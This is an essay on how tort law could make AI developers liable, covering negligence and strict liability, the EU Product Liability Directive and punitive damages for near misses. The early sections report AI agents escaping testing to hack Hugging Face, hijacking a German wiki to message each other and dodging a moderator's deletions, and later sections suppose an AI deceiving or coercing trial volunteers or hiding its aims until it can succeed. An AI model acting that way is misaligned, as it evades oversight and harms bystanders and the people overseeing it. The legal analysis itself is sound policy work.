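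Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The computing power would have gone to Hugging Face's community of developers, and the $100 million was not an estimate of the company's losses.

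OpenAI also bore costs. Its investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Some of that may have come out of its existing research budget. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks, and its new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These costs give OpenAI a reason to prevent another escape, but they don't compensate anyone outside the company.

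Another group of agents took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, in May and June and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. A moderator began deleting their entries in June, and the agents made backup copies on other pages, according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026). Two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits in late August by searching the open web, according to Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026). Reuters published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but confirmed it only after the report.

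The moderator had to spend time on the clean-up. No lawyer would normally take such a case for a share of the damages, and until September the moderator may not have known whom to sue. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, and the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report. But a report to a regulator doesn't necessarily reach the victim.

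California alleges that OpenAI's agents also uploaded thousands of software packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May and removed more than 500 packages. The state says OpenAI privately admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Forlini reports that Anthropic found three similar cases when it reviewed its own tests.

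### Why hacking law fits badly

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face for the company's benefit, the obvious remedy would be a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue, and courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it has no intent that a court could attribute to OpenAI, and the people at OpenAI who set up the tests did not intend a break-in. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which is the most natural description of what went wrong.

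Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and still nobody would be liable. Hacking statutes are the clearest example. A victim can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent. But a company like Hugging Face would then have to overcome the rule against recovering purely economic losses, because its main costs are staff time and security repairs. It might argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its systems.

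California's law is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under it on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness ordinarily means believing a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirming it, so carelessly missing a warning isn't enough. The case may therefore depend largely on whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the earlier escapes and chose not to look further.

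LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, the law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove the rest of its case, including knowledge where the statute requires it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

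LASST wasn't the victim of the hack, and California's hacking statute lets only the owner or lessee of the affected system or data sue for damages. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to divert work and money to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI from causing such unauthorized access again.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. A nuisance claim can rest on careless conduct, so it does not require proof of intent. The attorney general argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major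 developer has found.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that agents carried out against Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, but the state also wants OpenAI to restore what others lost or give up what it gained. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company's behaviour more than either penalty.

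### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make some claims much easier. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the central principle of the 1985 directive it replaces, which is that the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. Under the directive, free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

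Several companies may be liable for the same harm, including one that supplied a defective component, such as an AI model, for another company's product. The victim can then claim the full amount from any of them, and a contract can't remove that right. In the hospital example, if one of two liable companies were bankrupt, a European patient could still claim full compensation from the other.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. In the United States, a claimant whose case survives the first stage can demand internal documents from the defendant, but most European countries have no such procedure. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

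- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers may rely heavily on this defence because they often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

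Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, except data used even partly for work. It doesn't cover purely economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. Victims of those harms must rely on other laws, mostly national ones, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

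Member states also have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a state misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

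The new rules would have done little for the victims of the 2026 break-ins. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive because it is a company. DseWiki's moderator lost time, which the directive doesn't count as damage. Developers also aren't liable for products they never put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude an experimental model that escapes during testing.

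## Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Victims who rely on the European directive don't have to prove that a company was careless, but most American claimants do. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence but still pays under strict liability. In the simple accident example, both rules led an injurer to take moderate care. But they have different effects on whether a developer releases a model at all, a decision that example left out.

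### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Even careful drivers occasionally hit pedestrians, and every extra mile adds to the risk. Under negligence, drivers who always take due care never pay for these accidents, so they have no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident, so they have reason to make only trips that are worth more to them than the expected harm. A strictly liable taxi firm would add the expected harm to its fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

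For a frontier developer, the amount of activity includes how many models it releases and how many people can use them. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would call reasonable, but releasing its model to everyone would still cause $20 million of expected harm to third parties while earning the developer $12 million. It would release the model under negligence, because it would owe nothing for that harm, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $8 million.

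The developer may also be able to offer the model only to businesses it has vetted. Suppose this would earn $5 million and leave $1 million of expected harm. The table shows all three choices in millions of dollars, with the developer's best result under each rule in bold.

| Choice | Earnings | Expected harm | Result under negligence | Result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
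| Vetted businesses only | 5 | 1 | 5 | **4** |
| General release | 12 | 20 | **12** | −8 |

Strict liability leads to the limited release, which is also best for society if the developer's earnings are the model's whole benefit, but often they aren't. If the public would pay another $15 million for a general release, the developer can raise its price, as the taxi firm does, and make $7 million after paying for the harm. But it can't charge for every benefit. Other people may make discoveries with the model that earn the developer nothing, and strict liability can then stop a release that was worth having.

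Negligence would also lead the developer to choose the limited release if courts applied Hand's formula to that decision. Keeping the model from the general public costs the developer $7 million in earnings and prevents $19 million of expected harm, so a general release looks careless. But courts rarely examine decisions of this kind. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary or a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects that courts will similarly avoid asking whether a developer should have built its model.

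He is probably right about building a model, but it is less clear that he is right about releasing one. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse, and a claimant could cite such examples to argue that a staged release is an ordinary precaution. The choice of liability rule matters less when courts are willing to examine more of a developer's decisions. Courts can also reduce the difference between the rules somewhat by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. Shavell notes that this reduces accidents and makes the activity less profitable, so people do less of it.

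### Weil's case for strict liability

Nobody knows how to build highly reliable AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence works badly in this situation. A court can't be very confident about which precautions were reasonable when experts are still looking for ones that work.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then gets around its safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The developer probably isn't liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, the court wouldn't need to judge the safeguards.

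Negligence also gives developers little reason to invent better precautions, because courts require only established ones. Suppose $3 million of research would reduce the harm from the general release from $20 million to $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the research, release the model to everyone and make $7 million. Under negligence, it would make $12 million by skipping the research, since no court would call it careless for lacking a technique that didn't exist. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want to rely mainly on regulation and worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. In a reply to them, Weil says even they accept that only strict liability rewards this kind of research.

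American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and AI development might fit this category. The activity ordinarily has to be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks training and deploying models with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals can meet this test.

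A court might disagree on either point. Dynamite has a long record of killing bystanders, while much of the case for catastrophic AI risk rests on forecasts. Few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so whether the activity is uncommon depends on whether the court considers training or use. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues for dropping the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are.

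Weil considers strict liability for frontier AI a fairly modest extension of existing law, but he told AXRP that courts are unlikely to adopt it unprompted. A legislature could impose it, though he concedes that legislatures almost never pass laws to make liability easier. (He would also add punitive damages for risks too large to compensate.)

Negligence may reach further than Weil suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) relies on the tugboat case, in which Hand's court required radios that few tugs carried. Frontier developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards, so a court could find them negligent for omitting basic measures even if their rivals omitted them too. This is a good answer to Weil where a developer skipped a known precaution, but it doesn't help somebody injured by a developer that took all of them.

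### When others could have prevented the harm

Strict liability works best in Shavell's model when only the injurer can reduce the risk, but with AI, other people usually can too. In the hospital example, the company that built the agent could have restricted what it did, and the hospital could have kept better backups. If the developer pays for everything regardless, neither has much financial reason to take these precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI the general principle that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

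Shavell proves that no liability rule can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. He therefore describes choosing a rule as choosing "the lesser of two evils". Negligence leads to too much activity by injurers. Strict liability with a defence against careless victims makes both sides take care, but leads to too much activity by victims.

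For AI, the second problem looks smaller. Releasing fewer dangerous models may well be worthwhile, whereas nobody wants hospitals to perform fewer operations to limit the damage from cyberattacks. In theory, negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity would do better than either rule. But Weil points out that the tax would be hard to set, because nobody can readily measure how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds.

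Most American states reduce a careless victim's damages instead of refusing them. If a hospital has a valid claim for $10 million and the jury finds it 30% responsible, it recovers $7 million. A court can also divide responsibility among companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions allocates fault among developers and deployers for certain discrimination claims.

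Some evidence suggests that dividing responsibility makes people more careful. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any one of the parties responsible. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental death rates fell when states limited this rule, possibly because some companies could no longer rely on a richer defendant to pay. The disadvantage is that victims cannot collect a bankrupt company's share, as in the hospital example.

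Sharing fault also weakens Weil's argument that strict liability is simpler. To divide a loss by fault, a jury must decide how careful each party should have been, the question strict liability was supposed to avoid. Weil acknowledges to AXRP that fault shares fit strict liability less well. Juries may also choose the shares to get the result they want. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 51%. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above half than juries in states with no such cutoff.

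Limiting strict liability to harm to third parties avoids some of these difficulties. A business that deploys a model can test it, negotiate over price and decide how to use it, but a bystander can't. Shavell finds that if customers know the risks, market prices already give sellers the right incentive, so the choice of liability rule doesn't matter. The argument for excluding customers is weaker for those who misjudge the risk, such as children using a chatbot, and Shavell's analysis supports strict liability for harm to them too.

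*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making the developer alone strictly liable to third parties for the worst AI accidents, because the developer can prevent them most cheaply. This would simplify lawsuits, but deployers would owe victims nothing, so the developer would have to police deployers itself, for example by refusing to serve careless ones or charging them more.

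### Disputed causes and misuse

Under strict liability a victim still has to prove that the AI system caused the harm, which can be hard when the system only made a crime somewhat easier. Suppose 10% of the attacks in which criminals use a certain model succeed, and 9% would have succeeded without it. The model is then responsible for a tenth of the harm. If courts make the developer pay for every successful attack, it pays for ten times the harm its model added. If they require proof that an attack would probably have failed without the model, the developer pays nothing, because each successful attack would probably have succeeded anyway. Charging the developer a tenth of every loss would be about right, but American courts rarely award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm.

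Some harms are too indirectly connected to a company's actions for victims to sue it. Weil accepts, for example, that if one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous product, the victims could not plausibly sue the first company.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes strict liability when a person uses an AI system purely as a tool. When harm grows out of a long exchange between the person and the system, it favours determining fault by looking at who planned what. That requires good records, which the developer or deployer usually controls. If records are missing, a court could presume that they would have helped the victim.

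Misuse raises a question of fairness as well as proof. A carmaker doesn't pay when robbers escape in one of its cars, so a developer that did everything it reasonably could may object to paying for someone else's fraud. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) shares Weil's premise that researchers don't fully understand how to control AI systems but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It proposes protecting developers from tort liability for customers' misuse if they are certified as meeting a heightened standard of care.

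A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from liability for crimes committed with their products, but Weil distinguishes AI from guns. A manufacturer can't make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers already build safeguards that block some harmful uses and leave useful ones available. The threat of liability gives them a reason to improve those safeguards. If the developer doesn't pay, the loss usually stays with the victim, because the criminal often has no money. The victim may have been just as careful as the developer and had no say in the release.

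*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes an intermediate position. A developer could escape liability by showing that a user had defeated its safeguards with a sophisticated method. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent easy misuse. In practice the rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a court would again have to judge how good the safeguards should have been.

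### Does liability change behaviour?

The case for either rule assumes that people take more care when they expect to pay for harm. Motor accidents can be used to test this, because American states changed their rules at different times. In the 1970s many states adopted no-fault systems, in which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who was to blame, and victims can sue only if their losses exceed a threshold. This made drivers less likely to pay for the harm they did to others.

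Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. No-fault states, which limited lawsuits, also made insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance could itself affect how people drive, and earlier studies had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia therefore compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary lawsuits, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

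Cohen and Dehejia estimate that limiting liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 lives a year nationally. This is striking because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, which could kill them. But the estimate isn't very secure. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Some earlier studies found more deaths, some found no effect, and one found fewer deaths.

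Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, reached a very different result for accidents not involving motor vehicles, such as falls, poisonings and drownings. They studied state laws from 1981 to 2000 that limited lawsuits or damages, known as tort reforms, and associated them overall with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Like Cohen and Dehejia, they compared states over time and allowed for lasting differences between them.

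The table gives the estimates for the six reforms that had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis. The last column comes from a check that also allowed for a separate long-term trend in deaths in each state.

| Reform | Change in deaths, main analysis | Deaths over the whole period | Change in deaths, with state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −5,242 | −2.2% |
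| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | −11,798 | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | −16,841 | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −9,060 | −1.7% |
| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +14,160 | +3.6% |
| Telling the jury about those payments | +2.4% | +4,468 | −1.2% |

Most of the effects shrink or disappear in the last column. Limits on product liability account for the most lives saved in the main analysis, but their effect falls to about zero. The only result still significant at the usual 5% level is an increase in deaths when courts deduct the victim's insurance payouts from damages. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this reform does more harm than the others because it can leave an injurer with nothing to pay, which fits the theory that liability deters.

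They also suggest two reasons for the lives saved. Lower liability costs can make medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services cheaper, so people buy more of them. Victims may also take more care if they expect less compensation. They could not tell from the data which of these mattered. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), a separate study, found the opposite for road deaths, which rose by about 7,500 overall because of the reforms of 1980 to 2000.

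### From road accidents to AI

None of these studies compares negligence with strict liability. The no-fault laws restricted ordinary negligence claims, and most of the tort reforms changed how much injurers paid or what claimants had to prove. The road evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that liability changes behaviour, but it is little help in judging whether Weil has chosen the better rule.

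Developers might respond to liability more strongly than drivers do. They are large companies with lawyers, they plan releases months ahead, and they can compare the cost of a precaution with the damages they might owe. But drivers know roughly how likely a crash is because crashes are common, while a developer that wrongly believes its model could never cause a disaster won't expect a lawsuit or change its plans to avoid one. The 6% estimate therefore can't be applied to AI, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

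Rubin and Shepherd's explanation could apply to AI systems that reduce risk, such as a model that helps doctors spot cancers. If liability made such a model more expensive, fewer hospitals would use it and some patients could die as a result. The explanation fits less well when an AI agent injures a bystander who isn't the developer's customer. But limiting strict liability to third parties would not entirely remove the risk to patients, because a developer that sells one general-purpose model to everybody would probably recover part of what it pays bystanders by charging hospitals more.

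## Can lawsuits deter a disaster too large to pay for?

Strict liability and negligence both deter developers through the prospect of paying damages, but a company can't pay more than it has. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, a larger one costs it nothing extra.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to avoid the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm. A company is in the same position when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets.

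Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it saves society $2.5 billion on average (0.05% of $5 trillion). But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $0.5 billion on average, and the developer declines. In the precaution test, s can't exceed one fifth here, however strict the law is. The developer would have to be worth $4 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

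The same limit distorts the decision whether to release the model. The release carries $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer counts only $1 billion of it, so it would release the model to earn $3 billion. The developer also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from a disaster from $5 trillion to $2 trillion, because either sum would bankrupt it.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, which complicates Weil's case for strict liability. Suppose courts would treat the $2 billion precaution as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so it avoids the entire 0.1% chance of ruin. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves that chance. A developer worth $3 trillion would therefore take the precaution under negligence, where it saves an expected $3 billion, but not under strict liability, where it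 saves only $1.5 billion. This advantage disappears if courts could not say in advance which precaution they would require, which is Weil's main complaint about negligence.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a version of the problem from Dean Ball, who has proposed protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. Ball imagines somebody using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so the lawsuits would bankrupt it long before they covered the damage. A company of that size would save $0.4 billion by taking the precaution in the example. The problem is milder for Google, whose parent, Alphabet, was already worth more than $3 trillion in September 2025. Trout doubts that the largest developers are judgment-proof at all.

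Market value is only a rough guide, though. It measures what shareholders stand to lose, and victims would collect much less, because a developer's value comes largely from expected future profits, which a disaster would probably destroy. If the disaster would ruin the company anyway, by driving away customers or provoking the government to close it, the threat of lawsuits adds little deterrence.

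In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that the costs of such disasters are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them. If that's right, even a company rich enough to pay might do the same.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) warns that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Requiring every frontier developer to hold $5 trillion in assets would shut down the industry.

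### Evidence from industrial pollution

Pollution offers a good test of whether companies take less care when they can leave others to pay for the damage. A parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, but until 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or could have, while courts in others did so only in unusual cases, such as fraud. The Supreme Court then adopted a narrow national rule in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parents in the first group of regions more protection but changed much less in the second.

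Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They compared how pollution changed in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using emissions data from plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. Their main estimates control for anything that, in a given year, affected all of a parent's plants or all releases of a particular chemical.

In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to other plants. These plants also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

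Plants without a parent company gained no new protection, and their pollution did not rise, so a regional change such as a local boom is less likely to explain the result. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

This is better evidence for the judgment-proof problem than the road studies are for strict liability, because the ruling changed almost exactly the factor at issue. But it concerns routine waste, whose clean-up costs companies can estimate, rather than a remote chance of catastrophe. The study also suggests how a rich developer could deliberately become judgment-proof. If it put its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts respected the separation, liability would give it little reason to prevent an accident there, despite its wealth.

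### Weil's punitive damages

Nobody can collect after the worst disasters, so Weil wants developers to pay for the risk earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning harms small enough to compensate that show a much larger one could have happened. The award would cover the uninsurable risk the developer took, which is the risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies seem to stop at around $10 billion, but he would raise the threshold for uninsurable harm for a developer that could show it had bought more coverage.

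His main example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The patients can sue over their injuries. But the developer had presumably believed the system was safe, and couldn't have been confident that the fault would show up in a drug trial rather than in something far worse.

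Suppose that releasing the system carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1% chance of a near miss like the drug trial. If courts award $10 billion after a near miss, on top of the patients' compensatory damages, the developer expects to pay 1% of that $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected loss it imposed on everyone else.

Weil's formula for a single claimant, which he sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

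punitive award = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, $100 million in the example. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the release. If a near miss would injure 50 patients at a cost of $1 million each, C<sub>T</sub> is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million. Leaving the last fraction aside, each patient's punitive award is $100 million × ($1 million / $0.5 million) = $200 million, and the 50 awards total $10 billion. Weil suggests sending part of the money to a fund for AI safety.

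The calculation works only if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected at the time of release. At one point, Weil describes estimating it by working out how much harm the system has actually done. If a jury used that figure, $50 million, the patients would share only $100 million. The developer, with a 1% chance of having to pay, would expect to lose $1 million for imposing a $100 million risk.

The last fraction reflects how far the same precautions reduce both kinds of harm. E<sub>P</sub> is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of these elasticities across all the compensable harms.

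Suppose the trial system could injure patients in two ways, by deceiving them or by misreading the units on a prescription, each causing half of the expected injuries. Preventing deception requires a system that is honest in general, so injuries from deception have an elasticity of 1. A simple check on the units would prevent the other injuries but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so their elasticity is 0.2. The average is 0.6, and the formula assigns about $83 million of the $100 million to deception and $17 million to misread units. Without the weighting, the developer would face the same punitive damages for both and could focus on whichever kind of injury was cheaper to eliminate.

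The formula also limits what a developer can gain by preventing only the small accidents. The table shows how the original example, with a single kind of near miss, changes when the developer alters one risk or both.

| What the developer does | Chance of a near miss | Uninsurable harm expected | Punitive damages after a near miss | Punitive damages expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $100m | $10bn | $100m |
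| Halves the chance of a near miss only | 0.5% | $100m | $20bn | $100m |
| Halves the chance of disaster only | 1% | $50m | $5bn | $50m |
| Halves both | 0.5% | $50m | $10bn | $50m |
| Eliminates near misses only | 0 | $100m | None | 0 |

The developer can lower its expected bill by reducing the risk of disaster, but not by making near misses rarer, because each one then becomes more expensive. The exception is the last row, where the developer eliminates near misses and owes nothing for a disaster that is as likely as before.

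### Who estimates the risk?

Juries would set these awards after hearing experts for each side, who could easily disagree about the probability of disaster by a factor of 100. If one expert put the chance of the $10 trillion loss at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion. If another put it at 1 in a million, the award would be $1 billion.

Weil hopes to narrow the range with tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of following it, and the chance that it would do so if capable. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum for N, since evaluators may have missed some routes. The estimate has to be one a reasonable person would have made at release, with the information the developer had or should have had. A near miss can show what the developer should have known, but a jury shouldn't assume an accident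 was likely just because it happened.

He also argues that juries don't need to be accurate in each case, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, and errors cancel out if juries are right on average. This argument is weaker for very large awards. An award that is ten times too high may be more than the developer can pay, in which case it won't make up for another jury's award that was ten times too low.

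A fixed formula would leave juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that multiplies damages according to how many warning signs from a list were present in the accident. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that counting them equally is arbitrary. He would accept a simpler formula in a statute if someone found a good one, but he doesn't think the technical knowledge to do so exists yet.

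His best reply is that every policy on catastrophic risk needs some estimate of that risk, and that a regulator who writes detailed rules must also know which precautions work. But a jury has to name a figure, while a regulator can require a cheap precaution after deciding only that the risk is serious.

### What American law allows

Courts would have to change the law in several ways to make these awards. They require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a careless developer wouldn't owe any. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should be based on the chance of escaping liability, but they haven't persuaded courts, and Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect to have more success. He explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that courts couldn't easily drop the malice or recklessness requirement for AI alone.

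The Constitution is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court reads the Due Process Clause as limiting how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1. If courts capped it at 9 to 1, the 50 patients would receive a total of $450 million in punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million for a $100 million risk.

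Weil also says there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened. The closest case may be *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was the party suing, whereas the awards Weil proposes would be for danger to the public at large.

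He thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A state can abolish its own requirement of malice or recklessness, and a statute setting out the new damages would give developers fair notice, which might resolve part of the constitutional concern. A statute would also work sooner, because courts can only announce a rule when a case reaches them, and the first near miss might come too late to influence anybody. But a statute can't remove a constitutional limit, and the ratio in the example is far above the usual one.

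### Disasters without near misses

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that a disaster may come without any smaller accident first, and that his mechanism would not work for such risks. The number of near misses matters less than whether developers expect them. In the best case, the threat of an award makes developers so careful that no court has to impose one. Weil suggests two kinds of system that might reveal themselves early. One has narrow or short-term goals and doesn't mind getting caught, like the system in the drug trial. The other has larger ambitions but fails, for example because its operators shut it down after it starts swindling people online to gain resources. A system that behaved well until it could succeed would fit neither description.

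Near misses also have to be common enough for the developer to afford the awards. A developer worth $1 trillion can pay at most $1 trillion after a near miss, so its expected payment reaches $100 million only if the chance of a near miss is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the chance of the disaster. If near misses are rarer than that, the developer is judgment-proof against the punitive award too.

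The largest gap may be that a $10 billion award gives a developer a strong incentive to eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil agreed, in reply to a comment on his summary, that developers could have this incentive. He therefore emphasizes elasticity, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a developer could have prevented the drug trial injuries by barring its system from drug trials, the award should be small.

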